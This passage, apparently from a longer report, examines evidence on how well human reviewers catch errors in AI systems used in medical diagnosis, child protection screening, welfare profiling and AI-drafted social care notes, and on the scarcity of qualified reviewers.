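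Most of the errors discussed so far were suggestions that a reader could see and dispute, but when an AI system misses something, there is no suggestion to dispute. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors. Still, the result is a reason not to use a doctor's unaided skill, such as that of the Geneva residents, as an estimate of h.

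Studies across medicine fairly consistently suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that distinguished between right and wrong AI advice. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in tutoring, where lay participants followed wrong AI suggestions more often than tutors did.

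### General AI training

If experience doesn't protect doctors from AI errors, an obvious remedy is to teach them about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

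Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed set also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

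The trial shows that doctors with both medical and AI training can still be misled by flawed AI advice, even when they are free to ignore it. It does not show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. For example, if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall from the same advice, the course halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 7, it may have made doctors more trusting of the AI.

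To tell them apart, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to both training and flawed advice, then compare the drop among trained doctors with the drop among untrained ones. Measuring the difference between two drops as precisely as this trial measured one would take about four times as many doctors, or roughly 176. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warning cues, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

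A general course in AI literacy may also have limited results. A doctor can finish it knowing that LLMs sometimes invent things, but still have to reason through a case to tell which of six recommendations is wrong. Sánchez suggests that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, whereas a radiologist can check a marked region on a scan with little effort by looking at it. No trial has tested this directly, but if it is right, doctors short of time would save effort by accepting an LLM's diagnosis, and more AI literacy would do little to change that.

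### Knowledge of the particular system

Few experiments vary system knowledge on its own, although several of the oversight rules call for such knowledge. Some studies measure something close to it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), physicians who rated their own knowledge of AI higher made more correct diagnoses. But all the advice in that experiment was right, so these doctors may simply have been more willing to accept it, which would lower f but give no information about h. Radiologists also rated their AI knowledge higher than the other physicians did, so some of the apparent benefit may come from their skill with X-rays.

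The same limit applies to the main finding, that marking the problem's location on the X-ray raised accuracy among the physicians who were not radiologists. If the advice had been wrong, a misplaced mark could instead have made the mistake more convincing.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its first experiment, 175 university students classified images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system with a consistent bias made suggestions. The researchers told some students that the system was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group nothing about its accuracy. Students who were told how often it was wrong were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who were told how often it was right, although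 the two figures are equivalent.

Everyone had the same simple rule for classifying cells, so the groups differed mainly in what they knew about the system rather than the task. The protection was only partial. In a third experiment, participants who had a warning and the AI's suggestions still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

However, an overall error rate gives a reviewer only limited knowledge of the system. A radiologist who knows only that a tool is wrong 20% of the time can be more suspicious of all its results, which would probably raise f along with h. If the radiologist also knows that the tool tends to miss chronic subdural bleeds, they can focus that suspicion on the scans where the tool is more likely to be wrong. Vicente and Matute's participants were not clinicians and did not know where the system tended to fail. An experiment that gave a tool's local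 failure record to one group of radiologists but not another would come much closer to showing what a hospital needs to know.

Doctors may not build up this knowledge just by using a tool and seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system labelled 60 fictitious patients as highly or slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The study's 105 practising physicians, who had 13 years of experience on average, decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was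 50 for both.

The doctors' choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the other 30, mainly because fewer patients in the second group received the drug. To find the error, a doctor would have had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. Real clinicians have more information about each patient than these doctors did, but they wait longer for outcomes and often never learn them. Years of using a tool are therefore weak evidence that someone knows how it fails.

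Familiarity with a chatbot has not shown a clear benefit either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The trial included a separate analysis of doctors who already used it more than once a month. Their scores were 5 points higher with access to the model, but the confidence interval ran from 7 points lower to 16 points higher.

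### Whether a reviewer improves a system that outperforms doctors

The main result of that trial started a debate that continues. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through up to six difficult written cases with either conventional resources or the same resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so taking the doctors out would have raised the score on these cases.

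The comparison makes GPT-4 look somewhat better than it is. The researchers refined the prompt over several rounds before running the model alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts without training. The cases also supplied the history, examination and test results, and collecting those is a large part of a doctor's work. The doctors weren't reviewing in the strict sense either, because they could consult GPT-4 when they wished but nobody gave them its finished diagnosis to accept or reject.

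Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a real review in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees in Seoul diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, first alone and three months later while seeing an AI system's answer. The system alone was right 95% of the time.

| Reader group | Alone | With the AI's answer | Rejections of the AI's answer that led to a right diagnosis |
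|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 48 |

The last column counts cases in which the doctor's earlier, unaided diagnosis had differed from the AI's. Every group did better with the AI than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. The professors, for example, introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI was wrong on five photographs, which makes 15 assessments by the three professors, and they corrected 11 of those, a high h of 73%. But they also gave a wrong diagnosis in 27 of the 285 assessments where the AI was right, an f of 9.5%. To break even at this error rate, they would have had to keep f below 3.9%. The senior residents came closer to the AI's accuracy than the professors did because they changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

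Those losses included 33 assessments, across all three groups, in which a doctor gave a wrong answer after matching the AI's right answer three months earlier without seeing it. Yi and colleagues attribute these errors to readers' ordinary day-to-day inconsistency, which has little to do with distrust of the AI. Readers took a median of three seconds per photograph, so more careful reading might reduce the inconsistency.

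A hospital would have scored better on this test if it had forbidden its junior residents to override the system, but their review would then have been nominal and would not have met the UK's draft guidance.

The 95% figure may not hold in other settings. Two ear specialists had labelled the photographs, and the researchers discarded every image on which the two disagreed. This removed many of the doubtful cases, where a second opinion may help most. The same labelling procedure also produced the system's training data, so answers scored better when they matched that hospital's way of labelling. The doctors always worked alone first and with the AI second, so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

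People who defend human review often cite large screening trials in which doctors and AI together do very well. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is far stronger evidence than any of the small experiments. It shows that AI improved screening by radiologists, but not how much the radiologists improved on the AI, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone.

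Vinas and colleagues also note that studies in which people and AI together outperform either alone have usually used systems with low error rates. Their own experiments suggest that people may do much worse at correcting a system that is often wrong. Under the formula, a low error rate also leaves a reviewer little to correct, so a hospital can see excellent combined accuracy from a good system and a reviewer who contributes nothing.

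One approach is to show reviewers only the outputs about which the system is unsure, where errors are more likely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such items, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%). At that error rate, even a mediocre reviewer should improve on the AI. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong could have been due to chance. Even when errors are this common, reviewers still need some basis of their own for recognizing them.

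The case for keeping a reviewer is strongest when nobody can be sure that the system's error rate, p, will stay low, as the London breast screening trial illustrated. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of right outputs. If p jumps from 1% to 10%, this reviewer goes from lowering accuracy by 1.4 points to raising it by 4.2, assuming that daily use of AI hasn't eroded the reviewer's skill at correcting errors. Whether that protection justifies the accuracy lost in months when the error rate is low depends on how long a system monitor would take to notice the jump without case reviewers' overrides.

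## What caseworkers can and cannot check in child protection and welfare systems

In the medical experiments, researchers could tell good overrides from bad ones because they knew the right diagnosis. Child protection and welfare agencies rarely have a known right answer to compare decisions against. A caseworker who rejects a risk score often never learns whether the decision was right, so the agency cannot easily measure how well its reviewers perform.

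### Why a risk score is harder to check than a scan

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the answer now, from prediction, where some uncertainty remains however good the forecaster is. Experts can usually look again to settle whether a patient has a bleed, but a score for the chance that a child will enter foster care concerns something that has not happened yet.

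Later outcomes give caseworkers only limited evidence of whether a risk score was right. If a hotline worker rejects a high score, closes the case, and nobody calls about the family again, the children may have been safe, or someone may have gone on harming them unnoticed. If the worker follows the score, investigators visit the family and may move a child into foster care. A prediction of foster care then comes true partly because of the score. Officials also decide which children enter foster care, so placement is only a rough measure of harm.

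In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason to be cautious about any accuracy figure for such a tool. They add that caseworkers' decisions and the tool's predictions concern different outcomes. A worker may send someone to a family because the children need help this week, even if foster care is unlikely.

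Even the present facts about a family can be in dispute. In *Can AI improve decision-making and outcomes*, a 2026 CELCIS webinar on child protection, Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist who builds risk models for child protection agencies, described home-visit notes in which one worker reports drug or alcohol use and another worker visits the same family and reports none. A reviewer who checks a score against the file may find evidence for both accounts.

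### What call screeners in Allegheny County see

Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners on the child maltreatment hotline use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which calls to investigate. The law requires an investigation for some calls, such as those about sexual abuse. For most others, the screener can "screen in" the family, which means sending someone to investigate, or screen it out.

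De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how the first version of the tool produced its score:

1. Two models estimated, for each child, the probability of a foster care placement and the probability of another call to the hotline. They used county records on earlier welfare contacts, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
2. The software converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the distribution.
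3. The screener saw only the highest rank across both models and all the children on the call.
4. If any child's placement rank was 18 or more, the software added a "mandatory screen-in" label. The screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

Screeners need some knowledge of the system to interpret this number. It is a rank, so a screener who sees a 20 knows that the case is near the top but not whether such children enter foster care 10% or 60% of the time. Showing the highest rank among a family's children also raises large families' scores, because each extra child is another chance of a high number. Ranks of 18 and above should cover about 15% of children, but 26% of children in the cases that Stapleton and colleagues analysed had the mandatory label, perhaps partly because one high-ranking child is enough to label their siblings too.

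Allegheny County's predictive risk modeling tool gave no reasons for a score and displayed none of the data behind it. County guidelines strongly encouraged screeners to investigate the highest-scoring cases. Allegheny County DHS's evaluation of the rollout, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), suggested developing benchmarks, partly to win screeners' support and increase their use of the tool. Benchmarks could also help screeners judge when to doubt a score, but only if designed for that purpose.

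The screeners also had the call and could open the county's records, which hold hundreds of items on the children and adults involved.

### How screeners responded to wrong scores

After the tool had been running for some time, the county discovered that a technical fault had been giving the models wrong inputs, with some database queries returning zeros for families that had a history. Most scores were still at or near their proper value, but some were well off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what screeners saw and did between August 2016 and December 2017. It would have been unethical to run this as an experiment on real families.

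Screeners paid attention to the tool. The overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, but they shifted towards cases with high scores. The investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

Screeners also departed from scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. There was much less sign that screeners corrected for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

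The mandatory label gives a rough measure of how selectively screeners overrode the tool. They closed 43% of cases without an investigation when the label was wrong and about 29% when it was right, a difference of only 14 percentage points. The closures in the 29% were not necessarily all mistakes, since a screener may have known that another agency was already helping the family or that the caller's story was not credible.

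De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against faulty scores, and the study supports that, but it does not show that screeners recognised the faults. The results would look much the same if screeners had mostly decided from the call and the records and treated the score as one more piece of information, though either way their independent judgment protected families. These screeners had learned to work from the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether that experience mattered, and whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

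### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

A second group of researchers, Cheng and colleagues, studied what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone, and published their results in 2022. The county then sent them new data that corrected errors in how the records identified individual children. The same team repeated the whole analysis with this data in a paper cited as Stapleton and colleagues.

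| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Under the simulated rule, the county would investigate every child in the tool's high-risk band, which is 58% of all children and more than the screeners investigated. Investigating only the cases with a mandatory label would have narrowed the gap to 11.7 points, with 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children investigated. That is still wider than the gap the screeners produced, so the finding does not depend entirely on the threshold the researchers chose.

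However, a smaller gap does not prove that the screeners made better decisions about individual children, and the accuracy figures do not show whether they did. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. With the corrected data, the screeners were ahead, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. A screener has little chance of learning on the job what a research team could not determine from several years of records.

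Workers sometimes correct an algorithm's disparities, but seeing its scores can also reduce disparities in the workers' own decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children rather than with a stereotype. Both effects are plausible because a model and its users can make different errors.

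### How workers explain a score they disagree with

Workers who receive no explanation of a score have to supply their own. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) examines word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When their own decision differed from the score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to old records and particular risk factors and did not take context into account. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, although the researchers found no objection in principle to using algorithms.

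The caseworkers' theory is reasonable, because models of this kind rely heavily on past contact with public agencies and have no data on what a grandmother said on the phone that morning. But caseworkers could use the same explanation to reject almost any score, including a correct one. To judge whether it applies in a particular case, a caseworker would need to know how much weight the model gave to the family's history and how often families with a similar history had later come to harm.

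The Allegheny studies describe the tool's first version, which the county has since changed. Version 2, introduced in December 2018, added birth records and dropped public benefit records (Allegheny County DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). A screener who had learned to discount scores for families on benefits would have had to unlearn the habit. The county published a summary of a second evaluation in May 2024. In July 2026, *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk), a campaigning newsletter opposed to such tools, reported that a federal disability discrimination inquiry into the tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. It also described a new $6 million federal programme that offers state, territorial and tribal agencies money to pilot predictive tools, including during hotline intake.

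### Polish job centres

Review had much less effect in the Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged or forbade overrides of the software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The software also left clerks with little to contribute. Part of the score came from an interview at a computer. HIIG, a German internet research institute, gives the example of a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The clerk had to choose from 22 set answers, so an experienced clerk's understanding of the person's situation counted only as far as it fitted one of them.

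About 2% of people were assigned to profile I, 65% to profile II and 33% to profile III. Two of the three profiles could exclude people from some employment programmes. Clerks could change the profile, but did so "very rarely", according to a project summary published by NCN, Poland's science funding agency.

Heavy caseloads and managers who discouraged changes are a more convincing explanation than automation bias for why clerks kept the software's categories. In the government's own evaluation, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Many staff therefore seem to have passed on results they had little respect for, whereas automation bias would mean that they believed them.

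Not knowing how the system worked probably contributed too. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that Polish law set out the three profiles but not how the tool worked. A clerk who disputed a profile could point to the person's circumstances but not to a faulty step in the calculation. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* says that profiling became a routine procedure over time. The government abolished it in June 2019.

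### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authorities gave their reviewers more power and even less information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, they used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of containing errors. The model used several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An application scored higher the more it resembled earlier ones that officials had classed as incorrect. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, without telling that person why the score was high.

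A reviewer in this position knows only that something may be wrong, so they look for any fault. Files often contained one, and a missing signature on a contract with a childcare provider or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. An honest parent with an untidy file would then look like someone the system had correctly flagged. The file would not have shown whether the citizenship factor had raised the score.

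The review also came too late to prevent some of the harm, because the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. Reviewers had little incentive to clear people, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to show that their fraud detection paid for itself. Some of the harshest decisions involved no judgment. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, staff added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence by default, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

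The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, and Amnesty International does not blame it for all the harm.

Telling reviewers about the citizenship factor would have let them question it, but some might not have objected. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, having selected them by hand. A reviewer who already thinks foreign applicants are more likely to cheat will see a high score for one of them as confirmation, even with a clear explanation of the score.

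### Who checks AI-written case notes

Social workers now also review case notes drafted by generative AI. Councils in the UK are buying tools that record a conversation and draft the note from it. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research organisation where Imogen Parker works, studied these tools in 17 authorities. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the results in another webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The study is based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools, so it can show which errors occur but not how often.

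The social worker who held the conversation checks the note. In principle this is a much better position than that of a hotline screener, because the social worker was in the room and knows what people said. The social worker who found invented suicidal thoughts in a client's record removed them for this reason. Interviewees also described:

- misspelt names, and the names of the wrong people
- remarks about the weather or a family's pets, which got in the way of a child's distress about arguments between the parents
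- dehumanising language about children, which one social worker called "horrific" and spent a long time correcting

A person who knows the family will notice most of these on a careful reading. Parker suspects that a low level of gender bias across many summaries is harder to see. If the tool describes mothers' worries a little less seriously than fathers', each note may look acceptable to the person checking it. Someone would have to compare many notes to find the pattern, as in the London breast screening trial.

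Some social workers spent about two minutes checking the AI's note, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. An hour's conversation at 150 words a minute produces about 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes, a social worker can therefore only compare the note with their memory of the visit. That may work an hour after the visit, but less well at the end of the week. The tools may also make visits harder to remember, because notes are the main aid to memory and many social workers like the tools for sparing them from taking notes.

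None of the interviewees thought that errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Unless the study happened to recruit only careful people, some interviewees must have been overconfident. According to an extract from the institute's report in Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, some social workers were less aware of the risks than others.

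Training varies by council. Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland made it compulsory and trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note and that first-line managers do an extra quality check. Those managers can tell whether a record sounds like a particular child or like a machine. But they were not at the visit, so they could miss a well-written fabrication unless they went back to the recording.

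Social workers elsewhere have less support. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the study as finding that social workers carry full responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance. BASW, the social workers' association, has passed on the institute's warning that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes. This gives them a strong reason to check the notes but doesn't give them any extra time to do it.

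Councils often don't find out whether the checking works. Bruff says that councils tend to measure hours saved when they evaluate the tools, partly because they buy them to cope with a shortage of resources, and that many cannot afford a fuller study. A social worker who approves notes after a quick glance will look more productive in such an evaluation than one who corrects them.

The public appears to care whether a person checks AI output. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a care needs assessment. Some versions said that a social worker checked the AI summary afterwards. Carers viewed the process much more negatively when no check was mentioned, including on whether it was fair and treated the person as a human being. The versions that mentioned a check did not say how long it took.

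### Lack of knowledge, time or authority

Comparing these cases narrows down the possible explanations, although they differ in country, task and type of software. Nobody has run an experiment that changes only the reviewers' knowledge, time or authority.

People can override a system without understanding how it works. Allegheny's screeners saw no reasons for their scores either, yet they closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval. They could consult evidence from outside the tool, and the county expected them to use their judgment. Polish clerks were formally allowed to disagree with the system, but in practice some of their managers did not let them. Lack of time and authority is more likely than lack of understanding to be the main reason the clerks did not override it more often.

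The Dutch case is different because the reviewers had plenty of authority. With more time per file, some of them might have excused a missing signature if the rules had allowed it, but they would not have learned that citizenship raised the score. They needed knowledge of the system to learn that. They also needed rules and targets that did not reward accusations.

The Allegheny fault shows most clearly how much domain knowledge can achieve without system knowledge. Screeners avoided many of the bad decisions that wrong scores could have caused, but the fault kept producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, since a zero next to a family with a long record would have looked odd. They also see a danger that screeners would have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, where they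 could find the correct information.

Software can also save reviewers time. In Los Angeles County, a supervisor oversees 20 to 40 open investigations at once and depends largely on what caseworkers report. A model now searches the records every night and emails supervisors about the few new investigations with the most risk factors. One supervisor told Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop the tool, that finding the same family history used to take 41 clicks. Putnam-Hornstein told the CELCIS webinar that deaths and near-deaths fell by more than 20% in the three offices that tried it, compared with the 16 that did not. The size of the effect is uncertain because this is a developer's account of a rare outcome in a few offices. But the approach is sensible because it gives supervisors evidence to examine and leaves the decision to them.

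Agencies usually have to give caseworkers enough time and authority before training them. If a Polish job centre had taught its clerks exactly how the algorithm worked while managers still forbade overrides, the clerks would have understood the mistakes better, but unemployed people would have received the same profiles.

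## Where qualified reviewers come from and why they are scarce

An agency can change its rules to give reviewers more time and authority, but it cannot produce an experienced radiologist or social worker that way. People have to enter a profession, gain experience in it and learn about AI before they can review AI systems well. Their employer then has to release them from other duties, and they have to stay. Official statistics cover entry and turnover fairly well, but they include much less about how many people have learned about AI or have time to use what they know.

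### Entering a profession and gaining experience

The UK has too few radiologists even before hospitals ask them to oversee AI. The Royal College of Radiologists put the shortfall at 29% in its 2024 census and forecast 39% by 2029. Training a radiologist in Britain usually takes 12 years (five at medical school, two as a junior doctor and five in specialist training), so someone who starts in 2026 will qualify as a consultant in about 2038.

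ABMS (2025), the umbrella body for US medical specialty boards, reports 1,113 new certificates in diagnostic radiology for 2024, almost the same as the 1,092 issued in 2015. The total number of certificate holders overstates how many doctors are practicing, because it includes retired people. Across all specialties, about 30% of holders are 65 or older.

In these figures, a newly qualified radiologist also counts as much as one with 20 years' experience, although experience helped readers resist wrong AI suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Neither country's figure shows how many radiologists understand the AI tools in their own department.

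In social work the main problem is keeping staff. The Department for Education found that 17.3% of posts for children's social workers in England were vacant in September 2024, and 13.8% of these social workers had left their council over the year. Agency workers cover many of the vacancies, so families are not necessarily left without a social worker. However, an agency worker may never have used the council's software.

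If turnover is 13.8% a year and everyone is equally likely to leave, a council that trains all its social workers on a new tool will still employ 64% of them after three years. The loss of knowledge across councils is probably somewhat smaller, because some leavers join another council that uses the same tool.

Public agencies also struggle to hire people with technical skills. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled in 2024. That figure covers many kinds of technical job in central government, so it does not show how many councils looked for someone to monitor a risk score, or how many unfilled roles required any knowledge of social work.

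### Counting people who have learned about AI

Nobody knows how many doctors or social workers understand AI well enough to review it. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, finds no validated test of the skills clinicians need to judge AI output. The most widely used questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and asks people to rate their own competence, which they consistently overestimate. Research on health professionals has mostly measured whether they accept AI and are willing to use it. A hospital could therefore know from surveys that its staff are enthusiastic about AI without knowing whether any of them can interpret a false alarm rate.

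The closest thing to a count of people with both kinds of knowledge comes from clinical informatics, a US medical subspecialty for doctors who work on health data and software. In June 2025, the American Board of Medical Specialties counted 2,739 active certificates from the preventive medicine board and 233 from the pathology board, or 2,972 in all. That is about one for every 345 board-certified doctors and roughly one for every two US hospitals. They are unevenly spread, with 476 in California, three in Alaska and two in Wyoming. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal capacity to govern AI among the main gaps in US hospital regulation.

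Until recently, most of these doctors qualified through experience. The preventive medicine board's rules for this route, ABPM's *Practice Pathway Closing in 2025*, required at least 36 months of informatics work at ten or more hours a week, or about 1,560 hours. A graduate degree in informatics could replace some or all of that time. Giving medical advice while others built the software did not count. The board wanted doctors who had made the informatics decisions themselves, so the certificate is better evidence of knowledge of both medicine and informatics than a seat on a hospital's software committee.

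This route closed to new applicants after 2025, and new candidates must now complete an accredited fellowship, which takes two years. The change will probably reduce the number of new specialists sharply:

| Year | New clinical informatics certificates, or fellows entering training |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 413 certificates |
| 2020 | 164 certificates |
| 2022 | 306 certificates |
| 2024 | 222 certificates |
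| 2026 | 53 fellows matched to a training programme |

The peaks in 2017 and 2022 came when the experience route was due to close, before the board extended it. Another peak is likely, because ABPM's *Letter from the Chair* reports a record number of clinical informatics applications in the route's final year, and doctors approved in 2025 can take the exam until 2027. After that, the number of new certificates will depend on fellowships. The American Medical Informatics Association's match list (AMIA, 2026) names 53 fellows at 36 programmes. The country has more than 60 accredited programmes, and some may have recruited outside the match.

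A steady intake eventually supports a workforce of a fixed size:

size of workforce = new entrants per year × average years in the role

If certified doctors stay in the role for 30 years, 53 entrants a year can sustain about 1,600 of them, roughly half the present number. AMIA's *Clinical Informatics Board Review Course* cites a projected need for 6,000, which would take 200 entrants a year. That projection is a weak guide to the need for AI reviewers because it concerns doctors who support electronic health records, among other work, and because AMIA cites it on a page selling an exam course.

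Qualified reviewers are even harder to count in other countries. *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists* notes that the UK and Canada teach clinical informatics at postgraduate level but have no national board certification. Many British doctors may have the relevant skills without appearing in any statistics.

### Time released from other duties

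The clinical safety officer, the system monitor in the head CT example, is an existing role in the NHS in England. It covers the clinical risks of all of a health organisation's digital technology, including any AI. The NHS safety standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that adopt their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must appoint a safety officer, and health organisations need one too.

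The officer must be a clinician with current professional registration, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and must be competent in clinical risk management. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide by the consultancy Safehand, says that this competence normally means suitable training, and that the officer should ideally know the clinical field in which the system is used. An experienced surgical ward nurse could therefore qualify to oversee the bleed detector without being able to read a head CT, and training in risk management would not teach the nurse which bleeds the software tends to miss.

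Since April 2026, the safety officer a supplier names in the NHS's standard assessment of digital products no longer has to take training provided by NHS Digital, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). Suppliers can now choose from more people, but buyers lose one simple piece of evidence that the officer has learned the job. The requirements may change again, since a consultation on both safety standards closed in September 2026.

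BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a survey in which NHS organisations in England reported an average of about one full-time post each for these officers in early 2025. Hospital and other provider trusts averaged 1.3, and the boards that plan local services averaged 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers also have other duties. Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director, who has the authority to suspend a system but little time to investigate whether that is necessary.

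The same survey, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, reports an average of 107 digital technologies per trust, which works out at about 80 for each full-time safety officer. More than 70% of the technologies had no documented evidence that anyone had assured their safety. Most are probably not AI systems, but the same officers have to deal with all of them. Someone may still have checked the undocumented technologies, but an organisation will have trouble acting on a safety assessment it cannot find.

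Low staffing alone does not show that qualified candidates are hard to find. A trust with the equivalent of half a full-time safety officer may have failed to recruit more staff, or it may never have funded more than half a post. The survey suggests the second explanation, since the researchers found that trusts often saw the role as an addition to an existing job. If that is the main cause, training more safety officers would achieve little until trusts created posts for them.

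### Why people don't choose the work or stay in it

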